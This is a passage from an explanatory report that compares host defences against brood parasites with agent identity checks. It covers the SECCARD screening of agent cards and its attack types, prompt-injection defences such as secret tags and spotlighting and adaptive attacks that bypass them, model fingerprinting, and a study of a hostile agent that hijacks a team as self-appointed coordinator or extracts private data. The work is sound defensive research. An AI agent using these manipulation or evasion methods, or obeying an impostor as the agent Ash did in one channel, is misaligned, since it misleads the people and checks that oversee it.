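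Some receivers accept fewer impostors and also reject fewer of their own. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares prinias with three other hosts of the cuckoo finch, including the zitting cisticola. Zitting cisticolas lay eggs of six distinct types with few intermediates, and each female lays only one type. They rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 that were the same type. The researchers estimated that these birds would accept about 15% of foreign eggs chosen at random, compared with more than 35% in the other three species. The cisticolas rejected an egg of their own in only one of 90 trials.

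The comparison covers only four species, so something else about zitting cisticolas might explain their success. But in simulations, distinct egg types could reduce both errors even when eggs varied just as much overall. The trade-off in Reeve's model holds for a given pair of overlapping distributions, and clearer differences between members can ease it.

### Screening agent cards

An agent choosing a partner by its card faces the same sort of decision, since an honest agent's card may look suspicious and an attacker's may look normal. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) measured both kinds of error. They built SECCARD, which checks cards before an agent acts on them.

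A search of 36.1 million internet domains for real cards yielded 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion, which left 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card belonged to an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies, and its description included a sentence saying that the agent should be the top recommendation for such work.

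These labels describe only the wording of the cards. Nobody tested whether the 28 untrusted agents did anything harmful, and exaggerated advertising was enough to make a card suspicious. The 9% share of untrusted cards is therefore not an estimate of how many agents are impostors.

SECCARD first checks that a card has all the fields the protocol requires. It then uses fixed rules to give the card points for warning signs such as hidden characters, unsupported claims of superiority and skills that do not fit the agent's stated purpose. A card with 3 to 7 points counts as suspicious and one with 8 or more as malicious. Finally, a language model called the judge reads the card and gives its own verdict. The judge has no tools or memory, so a prompt injection in the card can do no more than corrupt that verdict.

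The researchers tested nine models as judges. They took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered copies of each, one for each type of attack. The table shows the lowest and highest share of altered cards that any judge caught.

| Attack | What the attacker puts in the card | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Instructions to the agent that reads it | 52–100% |
| Ranking manipulation | Boasts or comparisons that favour selection | 17–100% |
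| Evaluator manipulation | Text aimed at the security check itself | 20–97% |
| Skill deception | False or exaggerated skills | 13–98% |
| Skill chaining | Harmless-looking skills that are dangerous together | 25–98% |
| Out-of-context skills | Skills unrelated to the stated purpose | 18–100% |
| Unicode tricks | Lookalike or invisible characters | 43–100% |
| Context pollution | Large amounts of harmless text around the attack | 48–97% |
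| URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere unexpected | 53–100% |
| Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details | 27–98% |

The next table gives each judge's overall results. The researchers also had a language model write 260 entirely artificial attack cards. Only a verdict of "malicious" counted as a catch for attack cards labelled malicious, while either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted for all other untrusted cards.

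| Judge | Real untrusted cards caught (of 28) | False alarms on real benign cards (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Artificial cards caught (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% | 81.9% |
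| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% | 25.8% |

As a judge, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of all 282 real benign cards. The researchers emphasize a lower false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but that is one mistake on the 60 unaltered originals, which is too few to rely on.

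Results on real cards are also weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks. Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 real untrusted cards but only a third of the altered ones. The stricter scoring of malicious cards does not explain this gap, because the model caught only 40% of the altered cards labelled suspicious. A group that chooses a judge by its performance on today's mostly boastful cards could therefore be badly exposed to a determined attacker.

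### Choosing between two judges

In a test on real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the untrusted cards, compared with 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But it also raised more false alarms, flagging 5.0% of the benign cards, compared with 0.7% for Gemini.

If a missed card costs *A* and a false alarm costs *R*, the total costs on the 310 cards are

GPT-5.5: 3A + 14R

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: 5A + 2R

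GPT-5.5's errors do less total harm when 2A > 12R, which means a miss does more than 6 times as much harm as a false alarm. An operator whose agents handle payments might easily consider a miss that much worse, while one that only needs restaurant reviews might not.

The break-even point changes with the share *p* of untrusted cards. If both judges keep the same error rates, GPT-5.5 is the better choice when

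A / R > [(1 − p) / p] × [(0.0496 − 0.0071) / (0.893 − 0.821)]

The second bracket is about 0.6, using the exact counts. If 1% of cards are untrusted, GPT-5.5 is worth choosing only if a miss does more than about 59 times as much harm as a false alarm.

At that share, most of GPT-5.5's flags would also be wrong. Out of 10,000 cards, 100 would be untrusted, and GPT-5.5 would flag about 89 of them. It would also flag about 491 of the 9,900 benign cards, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, about 54% of flags would be correct.

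The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. GPT-5.5 is about 18 times as likely to flag an untrusted card as a benign one. With 99 benign cards for every untrusted one, rejecting a flagged card is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 5.5 times (99/18) as much harm as a false alarm. Below that threshold, an operator would do better to ignore GPT-5.5's flags.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. GPT-5.5 had the highest reported accuracy, 94.5%, but the researchers counted confusing "suspicious" with "malicious" as an error. If all that matters is whether to trust a card, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged 303 of the 310 cards correctly and GPT-5.5 judged 293 correctly. Trusting every card would have been correct for 282.

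The exact break-even points are uncertain. One judge caught only two more cards than the other, and the labellers at first disagreed about five of the 28 cards they finally called untrusted. Changing a few labels could change the ratio of 6 substantially. But the effect of *p* does not depend on those labels, and operators rarely know what *p* is.

An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by holding a flagged card for review instead of rejecting it, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues suggest. This lowers *R* and lets the operator use a stricter judge, as long as the reviewers can keep up.

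No threshold helps against an attacker who copies everything the judge compares. If a copied card differs from the original only in having a different, ordinary-looking address, its wording is as likely to come from the honest agent as from the impostor. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a judge strict enough to reject the copy would also reject the original.

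## Markings and passwords that are hard to copy

Members of a group can make their signals harder to copy by differing from each other or by using a password that outsiders have no chance to learn. For example, if every host female lays plain blue eggs, a cuckoo that lays blue eggs can fool them all, but if each female's eggs have their own markings, the same cuckoo egg will match only a few. Designers of agent systems have tried both methods, but they face the added difficulty that thousands of agents may run the same model.

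### Egg markings as signatures

Biologists call egg markings that differ from female to female "egg signatures". *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures with elevated information* (Caves, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) compared 11 warbler and 11 weaver species from southern Zambia. Cuckoo finches parasitize five of the warblers there, and diederik cuckoos parasitize seven of the weavers. The researchers measured nine traits on one egg per clutch from an old collection. One trait was brightness, three described the background colour as birds see it, and five described the pattern, including the size of the markings and how much of the shell they covered.

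The researchers then calculated each species' entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its eggs look. For *k* traits that follow a joint normal distribution (bell curves), entropy is

H = (k/2) ln(2πe) + Σ ln σᵢ + ½ ln det R

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of trait *i* among females, and *R* is the matrix of correlations between traits. Its determinant, det R, is 1 when the traits are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as one becomes predictable from the others. The second term therefore rises when females differ more in any one trait, and the third rises when the traits are harder to predict from one another.

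With two traits, det R is 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. If spot size and background darkness have a correlation of 0.9, the third term is ½ ln 0.19, or −0.83. If the correlation falls to 0, the term rises to 0, which adds 0.83 natural units of entropy, or about 1.2 bits. The range of egg types becomes about 2.3 times as large, although neither trait varies more. The same increase at a correlation of 0.9 would require females to differ about 50% more in both traits.

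This makes a cuckoo's task harder because neither parasite seems to choose nests whose eggs match its own. If the cuckoo species' eggs vary in the same way as the host's, a female's chance of very closely matching the eggs in a random nest also falls by a factor of 2.3.

Some correlation between egg traits is probably normal, because larger spots cover more of the shell and reddish backgrounds and markings share a pigment. But Caves and colleagues found weaker correlations and higher overall entropy in the parasitized species, and concluded that the weaker correlations were the main reason for the higher entropy.

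On a rescaled measure, parasitized species scored 1.04 higher than unparasitized ones. Greater variation in single traits accounted for 0.63 of the difference, and weaker correlations between traits accounted for 0.40. The evidence for the correlation effect is stronger, even though the effect is smaller, because it was statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The variation effect was significant only in the main version. The comparison covers only 22 species, and some that have no parasites in Zambia today may have had them in the past, which would probably make the difference look smaller than it is.

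### Uniform clutches or distinctive ones

A signature also works better if a female's own eggs look alike. Suppose that a trait has a standard deviation of σ_b between females and σ_w among the eggs of one female. If both follow bell curves, seeing one egg gives this many bits of information about who laid it:

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ_b² / σ_w²)

If σ_b is twice σ_w, an egg's signature carries about 1.2 bits. A species could raise this to 2.0 bits either by doubling the differences between females or by halving the differences within each clutch.

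Biologists had expected hosts to lay eggs that look alike within a clutch and differ from other females' eggs. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, tested this on warblers and weavers from the same region. Parasitized species did not have more uniform clutches on average than unparasitized ones. Among parasitized species, those with the most unpredictable combinations of egg traits had the least uniform clutches, a pattern not found in unparasitized species. The researchers suggest that once one defence stops most parasites, there is little selection to improve the other.

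Earlier experiments found that two of the warblers, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola, reject foreign eggs equally well, even though the prinia lays strikingly varied eggs and the cisticola lays only speckled or blotched turquoise ones. Both species also combine their egg traits unpredictably and have rather inconsistent clutches.

The evidence that hosts choose one defence or the other is fragile. The difference between parasitized and unparasitized species only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and it disappeared when the researchers left out two unusual species. They also found that species with more variation in single traits had less uniform clutches, whether or not they had parasites. This may come from how birds make eggs, since a process random enough to make eggs differ between females may also make them differ within one female's clutch.

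### Odours that differ between colonies

Ant colonies could defend themselves in the same way by having odours that differ more where parasites are common. *Is parasite pressure a driver of chemical cue diversity in ants?* (Martin, Helanterä and Drijfhout, 2011) found some evidence for this by comparing *Formica fusca* ants from two Finnish populations, where social parasites are common, with ants from two British populations that have almost none. The Finnish ants had more diverse recognition odours, but with only four populations in two countries, the difference could have many other causes.

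Jongepier and Foitzik (2016), in *Ant recognition cue diversity is higher in the presence of slavemaker ants*, studied nine populations of the North American ant *Temnothorax longispinosus*, six of which lived alongside a species of kidnapper ant. They kept 110 colonies in the same conditions for three months, so that differences in diet would not affect the odours, and then analysed the hydrocarbons of more than 1,000 workers.

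The researchers first had to find out which of the 31 hydrocarbons mattered, because overall similarity in odour did not predict how aggressively workers treated ants from other colonies. They removed compounds from the comparison one at a time, kept those that improved the prediction, and ended up with nine. In these nine, colonies differed more from each other where kidnapper ants were present, but nestmates were just as similar to each other as elsewhere.

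These ants seem to have become more distinctive without losing consistency. This may be easier for ants than for birds because nestmates keep mixing their odours. Distinctive odours could also help defenders recognise the kidnapped workers that join raids. These workers belong to the same species as the defenders, so defenders have to tell them apart by colony.

*Climate and parasite pressure jointly shape traits mediating the coevolution* (Collin, Macit and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same two species, did not find this pattern. Across ten populations, differences between colonies were unrelated to how common the parasite was. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the earlier study compared places with and without the parasite, whereas the later one examined its prevalence. The later study also analysed far fewer workers, so it could have missed a modest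 effect.

But the study raises two further doubts. Parasites were more common in warmer, drier places, so their effects are hard to separate from those of climate. The ants also seemed to recognize parasites and other colonies of their own species by largely different compounds, some of which occurred only on the parasites. A colony could reject an intruder with such a compound even if the colony's own odour was ordinary. The evidence that parasites drive diversity is therefore weaker for ant odours than for eggs.

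### Passwords in begging calls

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, seem to use a learned password. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) found that females call to their eggs (*Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*). After hatching, the chicks' begging calls contain a key element of their mother's call.

To find out whether chicks inherit this element or learn it, the researchers swapped eggs between nests. The chicks' calls resembled the foster mother's more than the genetic mother's, which suggests that they learn it. The calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks were the least similar. The researchers also played recorded begging calls to adult wrens, which responded more to the calls of chicks from their own nest than to those of other wren chicks or cuckoos.

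A cuckoo embryo in the same nest is also exposed to the password, but it seems to have too little time to learn it. According to *Forging a New Link*, host females start calling on about the tenth day of incubation, which gives their own embryos five days to learn the password but cuckoo embryos, which hatch earlier, only two.

The password does not stop every cuckoo. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* cites earlier work in which only 40% of wrens abandoned a nest with a cuckoo chick. Few cuckoos used the wrens' nests during the 2012 study, so it provides little evidence of how often a real cuckoo gives itself away. Cuckoo chicks can also adapt. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes young bronze-cuckoos that were moved to a thornbill's nest and gradually changed their begging calls to sound like thornbill chicks. This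 shows that they can match another species, but not that they can learn one particular family's password.

A more basic question is whether songbird embryos can hear at all. Colombelli-Négrel (2021) tested how embryos of several species responded to sound by measuring their heart rate, which slows when an embryo pays attention. Science News' *Some birds learn to recognize calls while still in their eggs* reports that at least four more kinds of bird recognized the sounds of their own species before hatching.

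Anttonen, Christensen-Dalsgaard and Elemans measured electrical responses in the hearing pathway of young zebra finches (*Progressive postnatal hearing development limits early parent-offspring vocal communication*). Two days after hatching, none of 15 chicks responded to very loud clicks. Responses first appeared on day four, in 8 of 13 chicks, and by day ten the chicks were about as sensitive to clicks as adults. If newly hatched chicks are functionally deaf, embryos presumably are too.

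The experiment did not include fairy-wrens, and its method detects only many nerve cells firing together. Even so, it casts serious doubt on learning in the egg, because zebra finches and fairy-wrens both hatch at an early stage of development. The egg swaps would still show that chicks learn from the female that raises them, but they might do so after hatching. A cuckoo chick would then have as much time to learn as a wren chick, and something else would have to explain why it usually fails.

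### Secret tags for trusted instructions

Software can give an AI agent a password too. In one design, the software generates a long random string, called a tag, and tells the model to treat only text with that tag as an instruction. In another, it wraps each web page or message in markers containing the tag and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who wrote the web page in advance does not know the tag, so they cannot fake the marker that ends the untrusted text.

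An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a long random tag. A random 128-bit string has 2¹²⁸ possible values and is easy to generate, whereas the bird in the example above gained only 1.2 bits by breaking up a strong correlation. An attacker is more likely to obtain the tag through a leak. The model needs the tag in its input to apply the rule, so an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat it. The tag may also end up in a log or in a message that the agent forwards to another agent. Changing the tag for every request limits the damage from a leak. Digital signatures avoid the problem of shared secrets because whoever checks them does not need the secret key.

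A more serious weakness is that the model may ignore the rule and obey text that has no tag. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) tested several ways of marking untrusted text on OpenAI models. The best cut the success rate of prompt injections from over 50% to below 2%. Spreading a marker through the whole text worked better than putting markers only at its ends.

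But those attacks were not designed to defeat the marking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences, including spotlighting, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An attacker who finds wording that the model obeys anyway does not need to copy the tag. Similarly, a perfect family password would not help wrens that fed every chick regardless of its call.

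One improvement is to have an ordinary program do the checking. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets the model respond to every instruction it finds, but tells it to label its response to the user's instruction with a secret tag. A program then discards all other responses. This suits a chatbot, whose unwanted answers do no harm if nobody sees them. An agent might send an e-mail or delete a file before its response is discarded, so the program would have to check each action before it happens. The method still relies on the model to tag the right response.

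### Fingerprints of the model behind an agent

A group might also want to check which model an agent really runs. Models differ in their phrasing, their refusals and their descriptions of themselves, and these habits are cues rather than signals.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a test based on such habits. The program sends an agent chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. With eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, even when the tester did not know the agent's other instructions. Models have changed a great deal since then, so a tester would need to collect new reference answers regularly, much as an ant has to update her template.

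An impostor can pass the test by forwarding the questions to the genuine model and returning its answers, while using another model for the rest of its work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied a related fraud, in which a company secretly replaces the model that customers pay for. Tests based only on the text of answers had trouble detecting subtle changes, such as a compressed version of the same model or a substitute used for only some requests. Wording the test questions like ordinary work and asking them at random times would make forwarding harder.

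Even a perfect test identifies only the model, not who controls the agent. An attacker can rent the same model that an honest operator uses, and their agents will then have the same fingerprint. In this respect, a model's fingerprint is more like a species' odour than a colony's.

How much a fingerprint reveals also depends on how varied the group is. If 42 models were equally common, knowing an agent's model would give log₂ 42, or 5.4 bits of information. If 80% of agents ran one model and the rest were split equally among the other 41 models, knowing an agent's model would give only 1.8 bits on average. An attacker who chose the popular model would match four agents out of five.

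### One forgery for many agents

The comparison with birds is weakest here because copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so a false message that fools one agent may fool thousands. Prinia females lay eggs that look different from one another's, so a cuckoo's egg that fools one female may fail in the next nest. An attacker can also rent the model and practise in private, whereas a cuckoo usually loses an egg that matches poorly.

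Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of fooling any one agent. If 100 agents make independent mistakes, it fools about five of them. If all 100 always react alike, it usually fools none, but one attack in twenty fools them all. The average is five in both cases, but a group that can cope with five hijacked agents may not survive when all 100 are hijacked.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Two agents with the same model may have different instructions and memories, and chance affects their answers. Even a single agent can vary, as Ash did when it detected a man posing as its owner in one channel but obeyed him in another. Uniformity can also help, because a developer can fix a weakness in a shared model for every agent that runs it.

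Using several models reduces the risk only if they fail in different ways. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked on some commercial models not used in the search, succeeding 66% of the time against Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% against Anthropic's Claude 2. Both models are long out of date, but Lupinacci and colleagues' more recent tests of instructions passed between agents also suggest that different models can share a weakness.

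Argentine ants may offer a closer parallel than birds do. *Divide and conquer* describes the hypothesis that these ants lost much of their ability to recognize outsiders in places where people introduced them, because the genes behind their recognition odours had become less varied. Their other genes had lost only limited diversity. If this is right, recognition depends on variety in the features that receivers check rather than on overall variety.

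A group of agents could likewise share a single model but give each agent its own secret tag. Someone who stole one tag could then deceive only one agent. But separate tags would not protect the group against a message that the shared model obeys without any tag.

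## Digital signatures and signed task records for agents

Unlike a secret tag, a digital signature lets an agent keep its secret to itself. Each agent has two matching large numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The agent uses its private key to compute a code, called the signature, for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that message.

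### A signature in small numbers

RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows the principle. Suppose a hotel's agent publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7 as its private key. To sign the message "5", it raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

5⁷ mod 33 = 14

A traveller's agent receives the message 5 with the signature 14, and checks them with the public key:

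14³ mod 33 = 5

The result matches the message, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changes the message to 6, the check fails, because the signature for 6 is 30.

With numbers this small, an attacker could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them on ordinary computers. Real systems also sign a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message does.

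*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) points out that a large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that most agent systems use. Replacements exist, but their signatures are much larger. An ML-DSA signature, for example, takes up 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra data could slow down drones and other devices with poor connections.

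### Old messages sent again

A valid signature does not show that a message is new. If the traveller's agent signs "book one room for Friday", an attacker can carry out a replay attack by recording the message and sending it ten more times, and the signature will be valid each time.

One defence is challenge-response:

1. The traveller's agent contacts the hotel's agent.
2. The hotel's agent replies with a random number that it has never used before.
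3. The traveller's agent signs that number together with its request and the hotel's name.
4. The hotel's agent checks the signature and the number, and accepts the answer once.

A recording of yesterday's answer fails because it contains yesterday's number. The signed answer also needs to include the hotel's name. Otherwise, a dishonest hotel could contact the traveller's bank, pass the bank's random number to the traveller's agent as its own challenge, and send the signed answer back to the bank.

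Agents can also stop replays without this exchange by numbering the steps of each task. If the hotel's agent has already accepted step 2 of task 81, it rejects any other message with those numbers. It can delete this record after the task's deadline, because it would then reject any replay as late.

No animal signal in the earlier sections works like this. A silverfish that rubs against ants picks up their odour, and a cuckoo chick that hears the right call can learn to make it. An honest animal therefore gives mimics what they need to copy it whenever it signals. With digital signatures, an attacker can see a million valid examples and still be unable to sign a new message. Even the fairy-wrens' password differs from challenge-response, because a chick repeats the same call every time. To match challenge-response, the chick would have to answer a new question correctly at each feeding, and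 its mother would have to recognize the right answer without being able to produce it herself.

### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent has had an optional field for signatures on agent cards since version 0.3, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the procedure. The operator's software first puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs the result and adds a note of which key it used and where to find the matching public key. The receiving software puts the card into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If an attacker has changed even one letter of the agent's address, the check fails.

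But this helps only if both sides use signatures. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the specification recommends that clients check signatures when a card has them. An attacker who copies a card and changes its address can delete the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect the change. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signing and checking are separate options that developers must switch on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

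An attacker can also sign the altered card with their own key. The signature is then valid, but it belongs to the wrong organization. Ghumare therefore advises clients to check the signature first and decide separately whether to give work to the organization behind the key. Clients can make that decision only if they have an independent way to learn who owns the key.

It is unclear how many operators sign their cards. The domain search by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found few public cards, though it would have missed agents listed only in private catalogues. Signing takes little technical effort because the Python and JavaScript toolkits for Agent2Agent include the code for it, but operators can still make mistakes. Lumar's *A2A agent card* describes a test for cards signed with an example key from published standards. Anyone can look up the private half of such a key, so the signature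 doesn't prove who signed the card.

### Signed web requests and delegation tokens

Agents can also sign their requests to ordinary websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs parts of each request, and the website checks the signature. This would stop an attacker who merely types the name of a well-known agent, as the operator behind the 32 false bots did.

*Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital (Loosemore, 2026), reports that some cloud agents already sign their requests. Other agents work inside a person's browser or phone and may look to a website like an ordinary logged-in customer. Adoption still seems low, since few legitimate agents in the Arkose Labs data disclosed a verified identity.

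A website also needs to know whom the agent is acting for. Many people give an agent their password. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) criticizes this in its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* because the records then cannot show whether the person or the agent did something.

A delegation token can name both an agent and the person it acts for. It might state that the agent Travel-7 may spend up to $400 on hotels for Maria until Friday, and carry the signature of the service where Maria logs in. In a common method called token exchange, an agent trades a person's login token for its own token with narrower rights. FusionAuth, which makes login software, has added token exchange for agents that act on behalf of users.

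Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so anyone who steals one can use it. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties the token to a key. The agent must sign each request with that key, so a stolen token is useless without it.

Permission is harder to prove in longer chains. If Maria's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, the third needs some proof that Maria's permission covers its work. WorkOS, another login company, notes that NIST treats this as an open question. NIST's post mentions a proposal called Transaction Tokens, which would pass the original permission down the chain and let each agent narrow it. For example, Travel-7 could let a booking agent spend $150 of the $400, but the booking agent could not let a third agent spend $200.

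### Names for agents and NIST's work

A naming service for agents would look up an agent's address and public key from its name, much as the domain name system looks up a website's address. According to Ghumare, Agent2Agent has no standard registry of this kind, so each operator has to choose or build a registry.

Budzyn and colleagues propose a shared ledger, run only by approved organizations, that would store each agent's public keys and a list of cancelled credentials. If a monitoring system found that an attacker had taken over an agent, it could cancel the agent's credentials for everyone at once. The ledger is a design rather than a working service, and it does not solve the problem of similar names. An attacker can register a name one letter away from a trusted one, and Budzyn and colleagues warn that a language model may treat the two as equivalent.

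NIST is working on how organizations can apply existing identity standards to agents. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments by April. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September NIST finalized general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

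NIST plans a demonstration project, more blog posts and other publications. In its August post, it argues that agents can build on standards that companies already use, but acknowledges that consumer agents are harder because a business has little control over those agents' identity. The US government has a similar problem internally. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies do not yet share a system for identifying agents.

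### One hostile agent in a team of four

Even if every agent signs its messages, nobody may be able to tell what went wrong in a task that several agents handled in turn. Laws and colleagues measured how much harm one hostile agent could do in such a system, then designed a signed record of the whole task.

They used AgentNet, which works by the hop-by-hop delegation described earlier. Each agent in a team of four held some of the information needed for the answer. They ran 20 tasks five times each and made one randomly chosen agent hostile in each run. Without an attacker, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91% of the tasks, and agents running the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 38%.

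The researchers tested 13 attacks. Five aimed to produce a wrong answer, four to waste time and money, and four to extract private information. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol. The last column shows how often the researchers' auditing system, described below, included the attacker among its suspects.

| What the hostile agent does | Effect | Attacker among suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a false answer | 100% of tasks fail | 100% |
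| Gets an honest agent to give a false answer | 86% fail | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% fail | 83% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% fail | 100%* |
| Alters the record of completed work | 43% fail | 100%* |
| Always delegates to the weakest agent | 3.7 times the input tokens | 92% |
| Sends the task out and back repeatedly | 3.5 times the input tokens | 100% |
| Pads the task with extra text | 7.7 times the input tokens | 100%* |
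| Appoints itself coordinator | 5.8 times the input tokens | 100%* |
| Asks one agent for its stored tasks | 94% of relevant tasks leak | 100% |
| Asks every agent for its stored tasks | 93% of relevant tasks leak | 100% |
| Asks which model an agent runs | 66% match with the true name | 100% |
| Asks for an agent's standing instructions | 1% leaks | 100% |

*The system also suspected one other agent.

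The task reached the hostile agent in about 70% of runs, and these effects apply only to those runs. An attacker that only gave false answers therefore spoiled about 71% of the tasks that the team would otherwise have solved. The figure of 7.7 also depends on how much padding the researchers added. They added less for Qwen, which could take in less text, and its input rose only 1.5 times.

As a self-appointed coordinator, the attacker edits the task so that it seems to require every agent to return its work to the attacker, which alone decides when to answer the user. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average number of steps rose from about 3 to about 36. The team still solved 79% of the tasks, so a user who looked only at the answers might not have noticed the attack. The attacker resembles the parasites that sound like queens, since both gain from a rank they do not hold. However, the agents were following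 what looked like the user's instructions, so they may not have been responding to rank.

### A chain of signed messages

Signatures on separate messages would show who wrote each one, but a dishonest agent could still leave some out or reorder them. Laws and colleagues prevent this by linking the messages.

The user starts by choosing a task number, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to take part, and signs all of this with the task. The agent at each step *i* then writes a message that contains:

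mᵢ = (task number, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, work done, work left, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁))

H(mᵢ₋₁) is the hash of the previous message. The agent signs the hash of its own message, adds the message and signature to the record, and sends the whole record to the next agent.

Suppose a task goes from agent A to B and then to C, and C tries to change A's result. The hash of the altered message would no longer match the one in B's message. C would also have to change B's message, which would require B's private key. Removing or reordering messages breaks the chain in the same way.

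Before starting work, the receiving agent makes five checks:

1. **Signatures.** It checks either the last signature or every signature and hash in the record. Laws and colleagues recommend checking them all, because this takes very little time compared with running the language models.
2. **Identities.** The sender and receiver must be the ones named in the message, and both must be on the user's list.
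3. **Original task.** The user's signature must be valid, and the task number, deadline and list must be the same as in the first message.
4. **Time and order.** The deadline must not have passed, and the time and step number must be right.
5. **Replay.** The agent must not have accepted the same step of the same task before.

The agent rejects the message if any check fails. In the experiments, these checks detected four attacks while the task was still running: rewriting the task, altering completed work, padding the task and claiming to be the coordinator. All four changed text that the user or another agent had signed.

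A hostile agent may also sign two versions of the same step and send them to different agents. The record does not prevent this, but if both versions reach the auditor, they prove that the agent cheated, because an honest agent signs each step only once.

### What the auditor can work out

An auditor can examine the complete record after the task ends. It first repeats the checks on signatures, hashes and order. If a task never came back, the auditor asks the agents for their records and suspects the two agents on either side of the last known handover.

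It also treats both the sender and the receiver as suspects when the receiver rejects a message, because the sender may have sent a bad message or the receiver may be lying about it. A hostile agent can therefore make an honest neighbour a suspect, but it becomes a suspect too.

An agent can obey every rule and still sign a false answer. In the auditor's second stage, a language model therefore reads a summary of each agent's assignment, result and handover, and names one agent as the attacker. This takes about three seconds. The suspects included the real attacker 98% of the time, averaged over the 13 attacks. The average precision was lower, at 83%, because the auditor suspected two agents for each of the four attacks that the live checks had caught.

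The 98% figure measures how well the system identifies a culprit, not how well it notices an attack. The auditor's instructions say that exactly one agent is an adversary and that the model must name one even if none is obviously malicious. A random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time, so the result is still impressive. But if a user requests an audit after an honest mistake, the model has to accuse an innocent agent. Suppose users request 100 audits and only 20 of the tasks involved an attacker who had passed the cryptographic checks. At the measured rate, the model would name about 19 attackers and 81 innocent agents.

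The wording of the instructions also affects how often the culprit is identified. On seven of the attacks, the rate was 64% with instructions designed to find ordinary mistakes and 96% with instructions that described an attacker's possible goals.

The researchers audited records of attacks on the unprotected system, so the attackers in these tests had not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew the rules could claim to be coordinator in the "work left" part of its own message, where it may write anything. The signatures would still be valid, so only the language model could detect the false claim.

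The protocol's guarantees also assume that users are honest, the auditor is trustworthy, each public key belongs to the right agent, and hostile agents do not work together. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet in an open group, since one attacker can register two agents. If an honest agent works between them, the first hostile agent could sign a new version of its message addressed directly to the second, which could then drop the honest agent's work from the record. The shortened chain would pass the ordinary checks, but the auditor could still discover the omission by asking the honest agent for its copy.

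### Authentic but not trustworthy

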